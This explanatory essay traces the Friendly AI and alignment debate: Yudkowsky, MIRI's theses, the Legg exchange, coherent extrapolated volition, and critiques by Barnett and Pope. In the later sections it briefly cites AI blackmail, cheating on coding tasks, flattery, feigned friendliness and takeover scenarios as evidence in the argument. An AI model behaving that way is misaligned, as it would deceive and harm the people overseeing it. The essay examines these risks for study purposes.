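# Friendly AI as a research problem: how it differs from building capable AGI, and why it is hard

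## What Friendly AI means and where the problem came from

Friendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals are good for people and stay good as the system improves itself. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who began writing about it around 2000. Most researchers now say "aligned AI" for roughly the same thing, and call the task of building one "the alignment problem". Yudkowsky and the researchers around him claimed that making a powerful AI good is a separate problem from making it powerful, and a harder one, and that nobody can count on the powerful AI to solve that problem afterwards. People in the field still dispute both claims.

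Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, while alignment research aims to make them pursue what their makers, or humanity, intend. The two overlap in practice, because a system that understands what its users want is also more useful to them. But they have different tests of success, so an AI that skillfully carries out a plan nobody wanted would be a success for capability research and a failure for alignment research.

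The worry about goals goes back at least to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a still better machine, which could design another. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the argument about Friendly AI is about that proviso. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that their organisation's purpose was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

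### Yudkowsky's change of mind

That had not been Yudkowsky's first concern. In the late 1990s he wanted to build AGI as fast as possible, and in 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to help bring advanced AI about, in the hope of enormous benefits. ("Singularity" was the usual word for the point at which progress becomes too fast for people to follow.)

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length design document, defined the subject as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The definition covers systems at that level and any level beyond it. A designer therefore can't rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since any method that does will fail once the AI outgrows them. The designer should also assume that nobody can restrain the AI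 by force. Yudkowsky defined Friendliness by behaviour and left the AI's inner workings open, but under these restrictions Friendliness depends almost entirely on what the AI is trying to do.

One of Yudkowsky's illustrations is a planet with a violent political dispute over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer traffic accidents, and each believes its own side of the road produces fewer. He argued that a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side minimises accidents, rather than take either faction's slogan as its goal. The example is simple because everyone shares the underlying value, and he admitted that he could think of no interesting real dispute argued in those terms.

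Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he described looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realizing that they would have been fatal if carried out. He had no code ready to run, but he refused to take comfort from that. Until then he had believed that the Singularity would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Even after he accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, he wrote, he had not felt that failure was possible. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", meaning that good intentions, sound scientific habits and being the best available team are no protection if the design is wrong. His new rule was not to proceed until he knew it was safe.

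This memoir was written six years after the event by someone with a case to make, so it is better evidence of what Yudkowsky thought in 2008 than of what he thought in 1997. The 2001 document supports one part of it. Its author took Friendliness very seriously but still urged readers not to give up hope too early of getting everything they wanted. The institute's own change of direction is harder to date. Burden et al. report that it moved at some unclear point from trying to create advanced AI to working on the dangers, and in the 2008 post Yudkowsky still said that he intended to build an AGI and did not yet know how.

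He complained there that his field had no place for such a person. He said researchers respected people who had code, or who were ready to write some once they had funding, but gave no credit for "I'm not ready". Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, replied in the comments that there was such a place, called theoretical AI research, and that a fair share of academics already worked in it.

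### The exchange with Shane Legg

Another comment under the same post produced the clearest short statement of how Friendly AI differs from AGI. Its writer was Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded the company DeepMind two years later. (Legg and Yudkowsky both posted under their full names. A second Shane also commented, and the site labels that person "not Legg".)

Legg found Yudkowsky's position unclear, but it seemed to be that researchers should work out an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this plan was risky because people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to build the first one.

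Yudkowsky rejected the division into steps. He replied that problems of Friendly AI are AGI problems of a particular kind, in which "large sections of the solution space have been crossed out as unstable". He regarded "do the right thing" as the AI itself rather than a module within it.

The post gives a small example of the thinking Yudkowsky opposed. Years earlier he had argued with a would-be AGI builder who was fond of evolutionary algorithms, programs that develop solutions through variation and selection. This person hoped to get a good AI by finding the right fitness measure, the score that decides which candidates survive. That plan assumes designers can pick a method of building AI first and then set its goal. Yudkowsky thought many methods don't allow this. If a method gives designers no reliable way to put a chosen goal into a mind, or to keep it there while the mind rewrites itself,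 no later addition will fix the problem, and they have to choose another method. On this account, requiring friendliness rules out most AGI designs.

Legg did not dispute this but said that it did not help. He argued that Yudkowsky's group was one small group among many, attempting "an even harder version of the problem" with fewer of the available methods. He thought somebody else would probably finish first, in which case the group's work would probably not affect humanity's future. Legg's own policy was to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that was likely to be the one that mattered. If someone was going to switch on a superintelligent machine regardless, he preferred one that would probably kill everybody to one that almost certainly would.

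Yudkowsky answered the point about rivals by comparing the problem to a blank wall whose height doesn't depend on anyone's skill or deadline, and said that a team that runs out of time has failed. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter whom several readers mistook for Yudkowsky, gave more of an argument, writing that safety is a very small target and that coming close still counts as missing. But Nesov also granted that a plan with a known chance of success, even 1 percent, would count as a Friendly AI design, and that people should use it if disaster were otherwise nearly certain.

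With that concession, the two sides are closer than they sound, since both would run an imperfect design to forestall a worse one. They disagree about whether ordinary, partial care about safety gives any chance of survival, or whether anything short of real understanding gives almost none. Legg's policy makes sense if partial care helps and is close to useless if it doesn't. A commenter posting as Yvain put the practical question well: how much Friendliness research is enough that going full speed has a better expected result than continuing the research?

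Legg had conceded that Friendliness was the harder problem, so the exchange did not really test that claim. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out a handful of basic problems that looked like "automatic killers" and that AGI researchers ignored, but he did not describe them in the thread. A hostile commenter, Caledonian, objected that Yudkowsky had offered no formal definition of "Friendly" and no quantitative argument, which was a fair criticism of what he wrote there.

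### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The institute changed its name before the problem it studied was renamed. In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the institute's Singularity Summit conference, and the institute agreed to find another name so that people would stop confusing the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January. The institute deliberately chose a bland name because researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" one. Its mission was still "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", but with the conference gone and its training in rational thinking handed to another group, it now did only research.

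MIRI stopped using the term "Friendly AI" in the autumn of 2014. A staff member wrote in the forum discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined* that drafts of the institute's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October and "aligned AI" by 20 November. The same person recalled that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had suggested the new word, but when another participant later asked Russell at a public event, he denied having coined it. A contributor to a second discussion, *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traced the phrase "the value alignment problem" to an essay Russell published in November 2014, and also found "value alignment" in a little-read 2002 conference paper. It is still unclear who first used the term. The same contributor judged that nearly all current uses of "AI alignment" descend at least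 partly from MIRI's, including those at the leading AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind.

MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" because its staff thought that teaching an AI what people value was only part of the problem. "Alignment" is also a looser term than "Friendly". Burden et al. call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An AI that faithfully served a tyrant would be aligned with the tyrant, but no one would have called it Friendly. It therefore matters whose intentions a system is following when someone reports progress on alignment.

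### What would count as a solution

The standard of success has changed even more than the name. In 2001 Yudkowsky started by describing a perfect Friendly AI, because he thought designers should picture the ideal before accepting any trade-off. A perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one of its programmers had misunderstood what that was, and a "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them had. If a later researcher wrote a better book based on a completely different philosophy, the AI would redesign itself to match. It would create no risk. Yudkowsky presented this as a goal, not a minimum requirement, and soon turned to practical design. But his quick summary of Friendly behaviour was still ambitious: "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

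Yudkowsky's next proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, had the same goal but no longer relied on a list of good things. The AI would work out what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", and act where those wishes agree. Bostrom later called this general approach indirect normativity. Burden et al. regard the proposal as more a design philosophy than a blueprint, and note that it does not specify how much agreement among people is enough.

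By 2008, Yudkowsky was emphasizing proof. Samantha Atkins, commenting on his post about his own folly, asked whether a human could ever be 100 percent certain that an AGI design would not destroy humanity. Yudkowsky replied that certainty was not the aim. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness means at the root of the system, a mathematical proof that the AI has this property when it starts (assuming the chips work correctly), and a formal theory of what happens when the AI modifies itself.

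In 2022 Yudkowsky disowned most of this in a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. The edited version on MIRI's site, *AGI Ruin*, opens by setting aside provable alignment, exact agreement with human values and certainty of survival. He would accept a powerful AGI that did one enormous and useful piece of engineering with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he wrote. He no longer considered moral dilemmas, which had filled many pages in 2001, an interesting part of the problem.

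Meeting the lower bar still requires a powerful system, because the engineering task must be what Yudkowsky calls pivotal, meaning large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He observed that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop another laboratory from building a dangerous AGI. Legg objected in 2008 that a careful group achieves nothing if a careless one gets there first, and Yudkowsky's definition of success now in effect includes preventing that outcome.

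Yudkowsky's pessimism is a stronger claim because he sets such a low standard for success. Few people would be surprised to hear that engineers cannot build a perfectly benevolent superintelligence. The claim that they are not on course for even a fair chance of some survivors is much bolder and needs better evidence. Yudkowsky does not think the problem is impossible, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He calls it hard because people must solve it in the time available, without a chance to try again after the first fatal mistake.

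This history raises three questions. The first is why the problem is hard, and in particular why a machine clever enough to remake the world would not also be wise enough to do it well, as Yudkowsky once assumed it would be. MIRI condensed its answer into five theses in 2013, and has since turned from technical research towards policy and public persuasion. The second question, raised by Good's proviso, is whether people could get an AI to solve the problem for them quickly, before they have any proof that they can trust it. The third, which follows from Legg's point about timing, is how far safety research now lags behind capability research, and whether the gap is shrinking.

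## Arguments that intelligence does not bring good goals

The most compact case against expecting intelligent machines to have good goals is MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013). In it, MIRI worried less that the wrong people would build a self-improving AI than that nobody knew how to build one with known, stable preferences. The paper makes five factual claims about AI and draws two conclusions from them about how hard building such an AI is, though some of its inferences are stronger than others.

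### The five theses

The *intelligence explosion thesis* is a more specific version of Good's idea. A clever enough AI can quickly make itself cleverer, for example by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing time on other people's computers, and then use the gains to improve itself further. MIRI held that this would carry the AI to very high intelligence before it ran out of quick improvements. A researcher whose remarks appear in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* recalled that, around 2018, they found a sudden version of this "completely implausible", in which a "seed AI", the first program people write, improves itself within days or months before anyone has seen anything comparable. The researcher thought that deferring to MIRI's writing would have led to bad predictions, but wasn't sure that MIRI had ever meant the sudden version as a forecast.

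The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any set of preferences can be combined with great intelligence. MIRI's example is an AI that reasons superbly and always picks whatever leads to the most paperclips. If the thesis is true, we can't infer that an AI is good from the fact that it is very intelligent. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, so we can't use it to estimate how likely it is that an AI people build will want paperclips.

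According to the *convergent instrumental goals thesis*, most final goals lead to some of the same intermediate goals. For example, filling a galaxy with either happy beings or paperclips takes matter and energy. A powerful AI could therefore destroy people without disliking them, because it had another use for their atoms. MIRI added the qualification that an AI can also have a basic preference against doing a particular thing, so one that loved people would leave their atoms alone.

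In the *complexity of value thesis*, MIRI claimed that human preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that outputs them is long. MIRI claimed this was true even of the idealised preferences people would have after long reflection. If so, no short formula like "maximise happiness" can fully specify what people value.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the point with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary, mindless device that brings about whatever its user specifies. The user's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The device doesn't accept English, so the user tells it to increase the distance between her body and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each added condition rules out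 one bad outcome, but there are too many to list, and the user also cares about her health, her peace of mind and even the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The last argument, the *fragility of value thesis*, is that an AI whose goals are 90 percent right does not deliver 90 percent of the value. MIRI compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly. It also imagined aliens who share nearly all human values but are much harder to bore. They might spend most of their computing power replaying one wonderful experience with trivial variations. MIRI therefore thought of Friendly AI as a threshold to clear, not something designers could improve by 10 percent at a time.

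### From the theses to the lemmas

MIRI called its two conclusions lemmas. The *indirect normativity* lemma is that giving a self-improving AI an assortment of good-sounding goals will end badly. For example, an AI with the goal of making people happy would turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. Designers should instead have the AI model how people make decisions, idealise that process, and use the result to work out the right thing to do.

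The argument here depends mainly on the complexity and fragility of values. If values are complex, any list that programmers write will leave something out, and if they are fragile, the omission will be disastrous. If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can't count on the AI to fill the gap out of general wisdom. But a bad list leads to disaster only if the AI pursues it without limit and nobody can correct it in time. The theses on the intelligence explosion and convergent goals make correction look unlikely, so anyone who expects slow progress has less reason to accept the lemma. MIRI also wrote as if programmers had to choose between listing good things and specifying an idealisation procedure. It didn't discuss training a system on many examples of human judgement, which is closer to what AI companies later did.

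The other lemma has the awkward name *large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness*. "Bounded" follows from orthogonality: if almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, good goals can too, so a Friendly AI is possible. "Large" rests partly on complexity and fragility, which make the goals hard to get right. MIRI thought another reason was probably more important, namely that the goals must survive "a billion sequential self-modifications", which puts stricter demands on the whole design. (Whether a system can prove that its successors will keep its goals is a mathematical question with its own literature.)

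MIRI conceded that any AI smart enough to modify itself without losing its original goals would tend to do so anyway. The extra difficulty arises if an intelligence explosion can start with a cruder AI, such as one that rewrites itself by trial and error and loses those goals. That depends on which kind of AI comes first, which none of the five theses addresses.

Predicting catastrophe from these arguments requires a further premise, that the methods people use to build AI give them little control over the goals it ends up with. MIRI observed that a superintelligence with randomly generated goals would do nothing people find worthwhile. That is plausible, but developers don't pick goals at random.

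Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares supplied that premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* traces their pessimism about alignment to three beliefs: that human values are a tiny and fragile target, that current training methods are poorly aimed, and that the problem resembles notoriously hard kinds of engineering. The reviewer compares their confidence to being sure you won't win the lottery, which doesn't require knowing the winning number. The comparison works only if training is like a lottery draw, and most of the later dispute is about whether it is.

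### How much a mistaken goal costs

The fragility thesis depends on how different values combine. Suppose an AI has ten units of resources to divide between two things people care about, x and y. As in MIRI's example of the aliens, x might be pleasant experience and y might be variety. If the true value of the result is x times y, the best split is five and five, for a value of 25.

Suppose an AI has ten units to divide between x and y, and the true value of the result is x × y. The best split is five each, which gives 25. An AI whose goal omits y puts all ten units into x and produces 10 × 0 = 0. An AI whose goal includes both but weights them wrongly might maximise x^0.9 × y^0.1. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/x = 0.1/(10 − x), so it chooses x = 9 and y = 1. The true value is then 9, which is 64 percent less than 25.

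| What the AI maximises | x | y | True value (x × y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x × y | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| x^0.6 × y^0.4 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| x^0.9 × y^0.1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| x alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Omitting a value is as fatal here as MIRI claimed, but misjudging its importance is not. A slight error in the weights loses almost no value, and even a gross one leaves over a third of it. Extra resources widen the difference between omitting a value and misweighting it. If the AI with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 doubles the supply to twenty units, it picks 18 and 2 for a true value of 36, more than a perfect AI could get from the original ten. The AI that omits y still produces no value, however many units it has. MIRI's threshold therefore fits missing values much better than misweighted ones.

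The example also depends on multiplying x and y. If the true value were x plus y, every split would be worth 10 and leaving out y would lose nothing. When MIRI wrote that several dimensions of value are each indispensable, it was in effect claiming that human values multiply. It argued this from examples, and the one about the bored aliens is persuasive. But values may also overlap. A mind that cares about friendship and discovery already has some reason to avoid endless repetition, even without a separate dislike of boredom. More overlap would make value less fragile, and MIRI did not estimate how much there is.

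### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, is the best-known attempt to deal with the complexity and fragility of human values together. The AI would act on the wishes we would share if we knew more, thought faster, "were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

The reply to the complexity argument is that programmers don't have to write the values down, because people's brains already contain them. A program that finds people and works out their values might be far shorter than one that states the values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes this point from a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that hosted MIRI's ideas. According to the same page, however, every formal proposal for such a program had been "immediately shot down" as of 2017.

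Indirect normativity is meant to address the fragility of value by making the designers' own moral mistakes matter less. MIRI imagined two projects, one with researchers 20 percent kinder than the other's. If each project wrote a list of good things, the lists would differ, and because value is fragile, the difference would be harmful. If both implemented indirect normativity correctly, the results might be about equally good, because both AIs would consult the same humanity. The approach also leaves room for moral progress, and because it gives the programmers no special say, rival groups have less reason to race each other.

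One objection is that people's wishes may not converge. Two people who disagree because one has the facts wrong should agree once they both know more, like the two road factions in Yudkowsky's 2001 example. It is much less clear that a psychopath and a compassionate person would come to want the same things, however long they reflected. If extrapolated wishes rarely agree, the AI has little to act on. Imagining that people had "grown up farther together" may increase agreement, but somebody has to choose the imaginary upbringing, and different ones could produce different wishes.

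It is also unclear whose wishes count. Bostrom pointed out that the designers must choose an "extrapolation base", the set of beings whose volition the AI extrapolates. They must decide, for example, whether it includes embryos or people with severe dementia. If it includes only humans, the result may be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. The designers could add a rule for widening the base, but then they would have to choose the rule. They can't use the extrapolated volition to choose the base, because it doesn't exist until the base has been chosen. The designers therefore still have to make some moral judgements themselves.

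MIRI itself raised the most basic objection, the computational one, when it admitted that it could not describe how to do such things "using infinite computing power, let alone finite computing power". Faster chips would not help, since nobody knows what program to run on them. Errors in the program could also do harm. Soares wrote in 2023 that pointing a superintelligence at an AI's imperfect model of a human would probably turn out much worse than pointing it at a careful human, because subtle flaws in how the model reflects would compound into large differences in its final aims. This is the fragility problem again, applied to the procedure for finding values rather than to the values themselves. Soares still thought that some kind of indirection was probably the right answer in outline.

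### Understanding and caring

One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent AI would make this work unnecessary. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, complained that MIRI's examples featured a "dumb superintelligence" that could outwit the whole human race, yet thought that "make humans happy" meant doing something to which every human objected. He argued that an AI that misunderstood happiness so badly would also misunderstand many other things, including whatever it needed to know to stop people from unplugging it.

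Rob Bensinger, who later worked for MIRI, replied in 2013 with the essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In it, a person wishes for a superintelligence to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The machine, which isn't stupid, weak or malicious, understands the wish perfectly but doesn't care what the person meant.

Bensinger's argument depends on the difference between the seed AI and the superintelligence it becomes. Programmers give the seed its goals when it is still too simple to understand a phrase like "be friendly". Later it understands the phrase better than they do, but it uses that understanding to pursue the goals it already has. The programmers could add an instruction to adopt better goals once it is wise enough to recognise them. But they would have to write that instruction in code too, using criteria for "better" that they understood at the time, before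 there was a superintelligence that could tell them what to write.

A reader of the essay illustrated the distinction with a tennis program that calculates a ball's flight in order to hit it but, because of one wrong instruction, moves the racket out of the way every time. Its calculations are excellent, and improving them would only make it miss more reliably. A forum reply headed *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard compared to the second thing?* gives a more general reason. Someone who wants an AI to understand economics can make it a good reasoner, teach it a few basic facts and let it learn the rest, but there is no such shortcut to making it value a particular state of the economy. False beliefs lead to failed predictions, which give a reasoner grounds to correct them, whereas having a goal that people dislike doesn't make any predictions fail.

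This refutes the idea that an AI which understands its instructions must obey them. Loosemore's doubt that a machine could be so foolish about happiness and so brilliant at everything else is harder to dismiss. Bensinger pictured a machine that stored its goal separately from its understanding of the world, so the two could be completely independent. They are less independent if the system uses its understanding of a request to decide what to do, and language models, now the leading kind of AI, look much more like that.

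### Whether language models changed the problem

Companies train large language models on enormous amounts of human writing, then train them further to be helpful. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what its users meant, without anyone having to write out human morality for it first.

Barnett argued that MIRI should therefore think alignment is easier than it used to. He distinguished an AI's understanding of human values from specification and motivation. *Specification* means having a function that people can consult to learn how good any outcome is. Understanding alone doesn't provide one, because an AI that understands might lie or keep quiet. *Motivation* means getting an AI to pursue what the function rates highly. In Barnett's view, MIRI had expected both specification and motivation to be hard, and GPT-4 showed that specification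 was fairly easy, at least up to the standard of an average person's judgement. He warned at the top of his post that he was not accusing MIRI of believing that AI would never understand human values.

Barnett had decent evidence about what MIRI expected. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Soares had also written in a 2016 paper that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task". The lemma on indirect normativity is also about specification. Barnett expected that near-future AI systems would not fail badly at filling a cauldron.

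Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. Complexity was one step in his longer argument. What has to get into the AI's preferences is complicated, and this adds to the danger because the only known ways of getting anything into those preferences are unreliable. In 2024 he added a foreword to his 2007 essay to make the same point, noting that the Outcome Pump isn't even an AI. MIRI's older papers support him. Soares warned in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's research agenda compared such a machine to people who learn what sex evolved for and see nothing wrong with contraceptives.

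MIRI did always distinguish understanding human values from caring about them, but Barnett is right that it also treated specifying those values as a serious obstacle. That obstacle has shrunk, and participants in the discussion disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that if values are complex, the message specifying what an AI should want is long and easy to garble, but with GPT-4 available it can be as short as "and now call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett accepted this as a fair account of his view. A defender of MIRI answered that an equally short message could have the AI dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up, which nobody regards as a solution. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI's own thinking.

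To state the disagreement more exactly, let K(V) be the length of the shortest program that outputs human values, and K(V | W) the length of the shortest program that does so given W, everything the AI already knows about the world. K(V) may be huge while K(V | W) is small, because a model that already has the concept of human values needs only a pointer to it. This favours Barnett. But the same model also has the concepts of what people approve of, what looks good to an evaluator, and what an instruction literally says. Pointers to those are probably just as short, and an AI pursuing any of these goals would behave much the same in training. Knowledge of human values therefore makes the right goal easier to specify, but several similar wrong goals are also easy to specify, and something in the training has to distinguish between them.

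Soares made the related point that the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning ones that stay good when a very powerful system pushes them to extremes. He never thought the hard part was getting a model to answer moral dilemmas as well as a person does. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said that a model trained only on text written before about 1990 would not come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition if asked what superintelligent machines should do. He considered this only a tangential test. It measures philosophical originality more than goodness, and a model could fail it and still treat people well.

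Yudkowsky revised his views, mostly towards pessimism. He called the rise of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success" because its workings are so opaque. He found language models slightly encouraging, since English sentences might become essential to an AI's thinking, and people could read them. A colleague conceded that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early.

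That admission weakens the 2013 argument more than MIRI has acknowledged. Bensinger's seed AI received its goals before it could understand them, whereas language models gain a fair grasp of human values while people can still retrain them. Developers can now try to use that understanding to shape a model's goals, as they do when they have it judge its own answers against written principles and train it on the results. This may not produce an AI that cares in the right way, but the old reason for thinking it impossible no longer applies.

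Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's view that prediction was never the issue, suggested a better way to state the remaining problem. He wrote that current language models do care about people's preferences, but that it is difficult to get powerful models to care robustly, which means without other aims mixed in, in situations unlike their training, and under far greater pressure to achieve results. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could build models that resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model break its rules, without extra filters. This claim is more modest than the one about a genie with no interest in anyone's wishes, and it has the advantage of being testable.

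Yudkowsky and Soares still make the stronger claim. In their book's online supplement, under *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, they allow that human concepts might get tangled up in an AI's drives. But they argue that most ways of getting something people value into an AI's preferences still end badly, because "[c]aring in exactly the right way is a narrow target."

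### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that "you don't get what you train for", largely by analogy with natural selection. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but the people it produced don't care about that in itself. They care about things like sweet food and sex, which used to lead to descendants, and once they could, they invented sucralose and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same from gradient descent, which adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network a little at a time to improve its score.

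Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who in 2023 put the chance of disaster at around 5 percent, thinks this analogy teaches almost nothing about AI. He divides any learning system into levels. The top level is the instructions for how learning works, which are the genome in people and the training code in AI. Below that is what the system has learned, which people store in the connections between brain cells and an AI stores as numbers called weights. Gradient descent adjusts the weights directly, but evolution acts almost entirely on the genome. Evolution can't change what someone has learned to value, and children don't inherit their parents' opinions through their genes.

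On this view, an ancient hunter and a modern ice-cream eater are two separate training runs of the same learning process on different data, rather than one trained system in two environments, so it is unsurprising that they want different things. Nobody is born wanting ice cream. People try it, their brains reward them, and they want more. Pope concludes that AI developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, though he admits that this is hard, since modern reward systems are often themselves learned and their makers don't fully know what those systems reward. He adds that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them value it, whereas a language model does have a concept of human values while its developers are training it.

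Pope also rejects the lottery picture. The space of possible minds may be vast, but the minds people can build in the near future are a small part of it, because few learning methods work well and nearly all the useful data comes from humans. He also points out, as the 2013 theses did not, that even if any goal can go with any level of intelligence, training may not instil every goal equally easily. Yudkowsky had said in an interview that it might be harder to get an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, without destroying the world as a side effect, than to align it with basic morality. Pope agreed that this was likely but didn't find it worrying, because nobody has ever duplicated a strawberry for a model to learn from, while people have left countless examples of decent behaviour.

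These objections seriously weaken the analogy as a source of confidence, but they don't show that training works, and some evidence for the pessimists doesn't involve evolution. *IABIED Book Review* describes a game-playing AI that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin it was meant to collect, because in training the coin was always at the end. Gradient descent could adjust every weight directly but still produced the wrong goal, because nothing in the training favored the right one. Another reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, addresses a later essay in which Pope predicted that alignment techniques would mostly survive sudden jumps in capability. It sets evolution aside and asks why the kind of AI progress that Pope himself describes could not speed things up by orders of magnitude.

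Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop the objection into an attack on the book's whole method in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the answer. They repeat the point about genomes and suggest that human upbringing is a closer parallel to training. A child raised in a culture where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehaviour such as blackmail, cheating on programming tasks, flattery and praise of Hitler as signs of "alien drives". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu say all of it is better evidence for "human drives", since people do these things too.

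Their description of AIs as morally similar to humans seems right, but it is less comforting than they suggest. They argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs of this kind. But many people in history behaved well until they had power, and an AI with familiar human vices and no equals to restrain it could still do enormous harm. Their description is, however, evidence against the claim that training produces minds with no recognisably human desires.

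Barnett and colleagues' charge that the theory is unfalsifiable has more force. If a friendly AI might always be pretending, then friendly behaviour never counts against the theory, and they note that one could argue the same way about a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial defence. A company has trained its chatbot to sound friendly, and nobody has done that to the co-worker, so the chatbot's friendliness is weaker evidence. It is still evidence, though, and anyone who gives it no weight should at least name some other observation that would count against the theory.

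## Arguments that safety research is slower and less forgiving than capability research

Working out how to give an AI good goals is useful only if it is done in time. MIRI's lemma of extra difficulty was about the finished design, which has to meet stricter demands than an ordinary AI. Yudkowsky and others have also argued that the research behind such a design is at a disadvantage compared with capability research, because it depends on long chains of insight, its results are hard to check, and the most important test comes only once. These claims are largely independent, and some people who reject one accept another.

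### Serial depth

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked whether slower economic growth would give the world a better chance of Friendly AI. He thought growth would be an enormous good if the future held only steady technological progress. But he expected a race between Friendly AI and unfriendly AI, meaning a powerful AI whose makers haven't solved the problem of its goals. He thought the most likely reason for losing was the "total serial research depth" of a theory of stable self-improvement. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done in sequence because each depends on the result of the last.

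Yudkowsky expected work on Friendly AI to be "mathier and more insight-based", whereas people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from pieces that separate groups had worked out at the same time. Unfriendly AI would probably also gain more from computing power. A richer world has more researchers and more computers, so economic growth would speed up unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI. He said he would prefer worlds in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to worlds in which it was due in 2035.

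A simple model makes the effect clear. Suppose each problem would take today's researchers 20 years. People can share out a fraction p of the work, but have to do the rest in order. If the number of researchers grows n times, the job takes

T = 20 × [(1 − p) + p/n] years.

Suppose capability and safety research would each take 20 years with their current workforces, and that the share of work that can be done in parallel, p, is 0.8 for capability and 0.4 for safety. If both workforces grow tenfold, capability research takes 20 × (0.2 + 0.08) = 5.6 years and safety research takes 20 × (0.6 + 0.04) = 12.8 years. Safety research then finishes 7.2 years after capability research.

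| Growth in researchers | Capability | Safety | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 20 years | 0 years |
| 2 times | 12 years | 16 years | 4 years |
| 10 times | 5.6 years | 12.8 years | 7.2 years |
| Unlimited | 4 years | 12 years | 8 years |

Doubling both workforces opens half of the largest possible gap. After a tenfold increase in both, hiring more safety researchers can't close the gap, because even an unlimited number would need 12 years to finish. But ten times as many safety researchers would finish first if the capability workforce grew less than about 1.8 times.

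Soares has used a harsher example, in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of those in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Hiring more people then cannot finish the work in under 25 years. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on whether the real ones resemble them.

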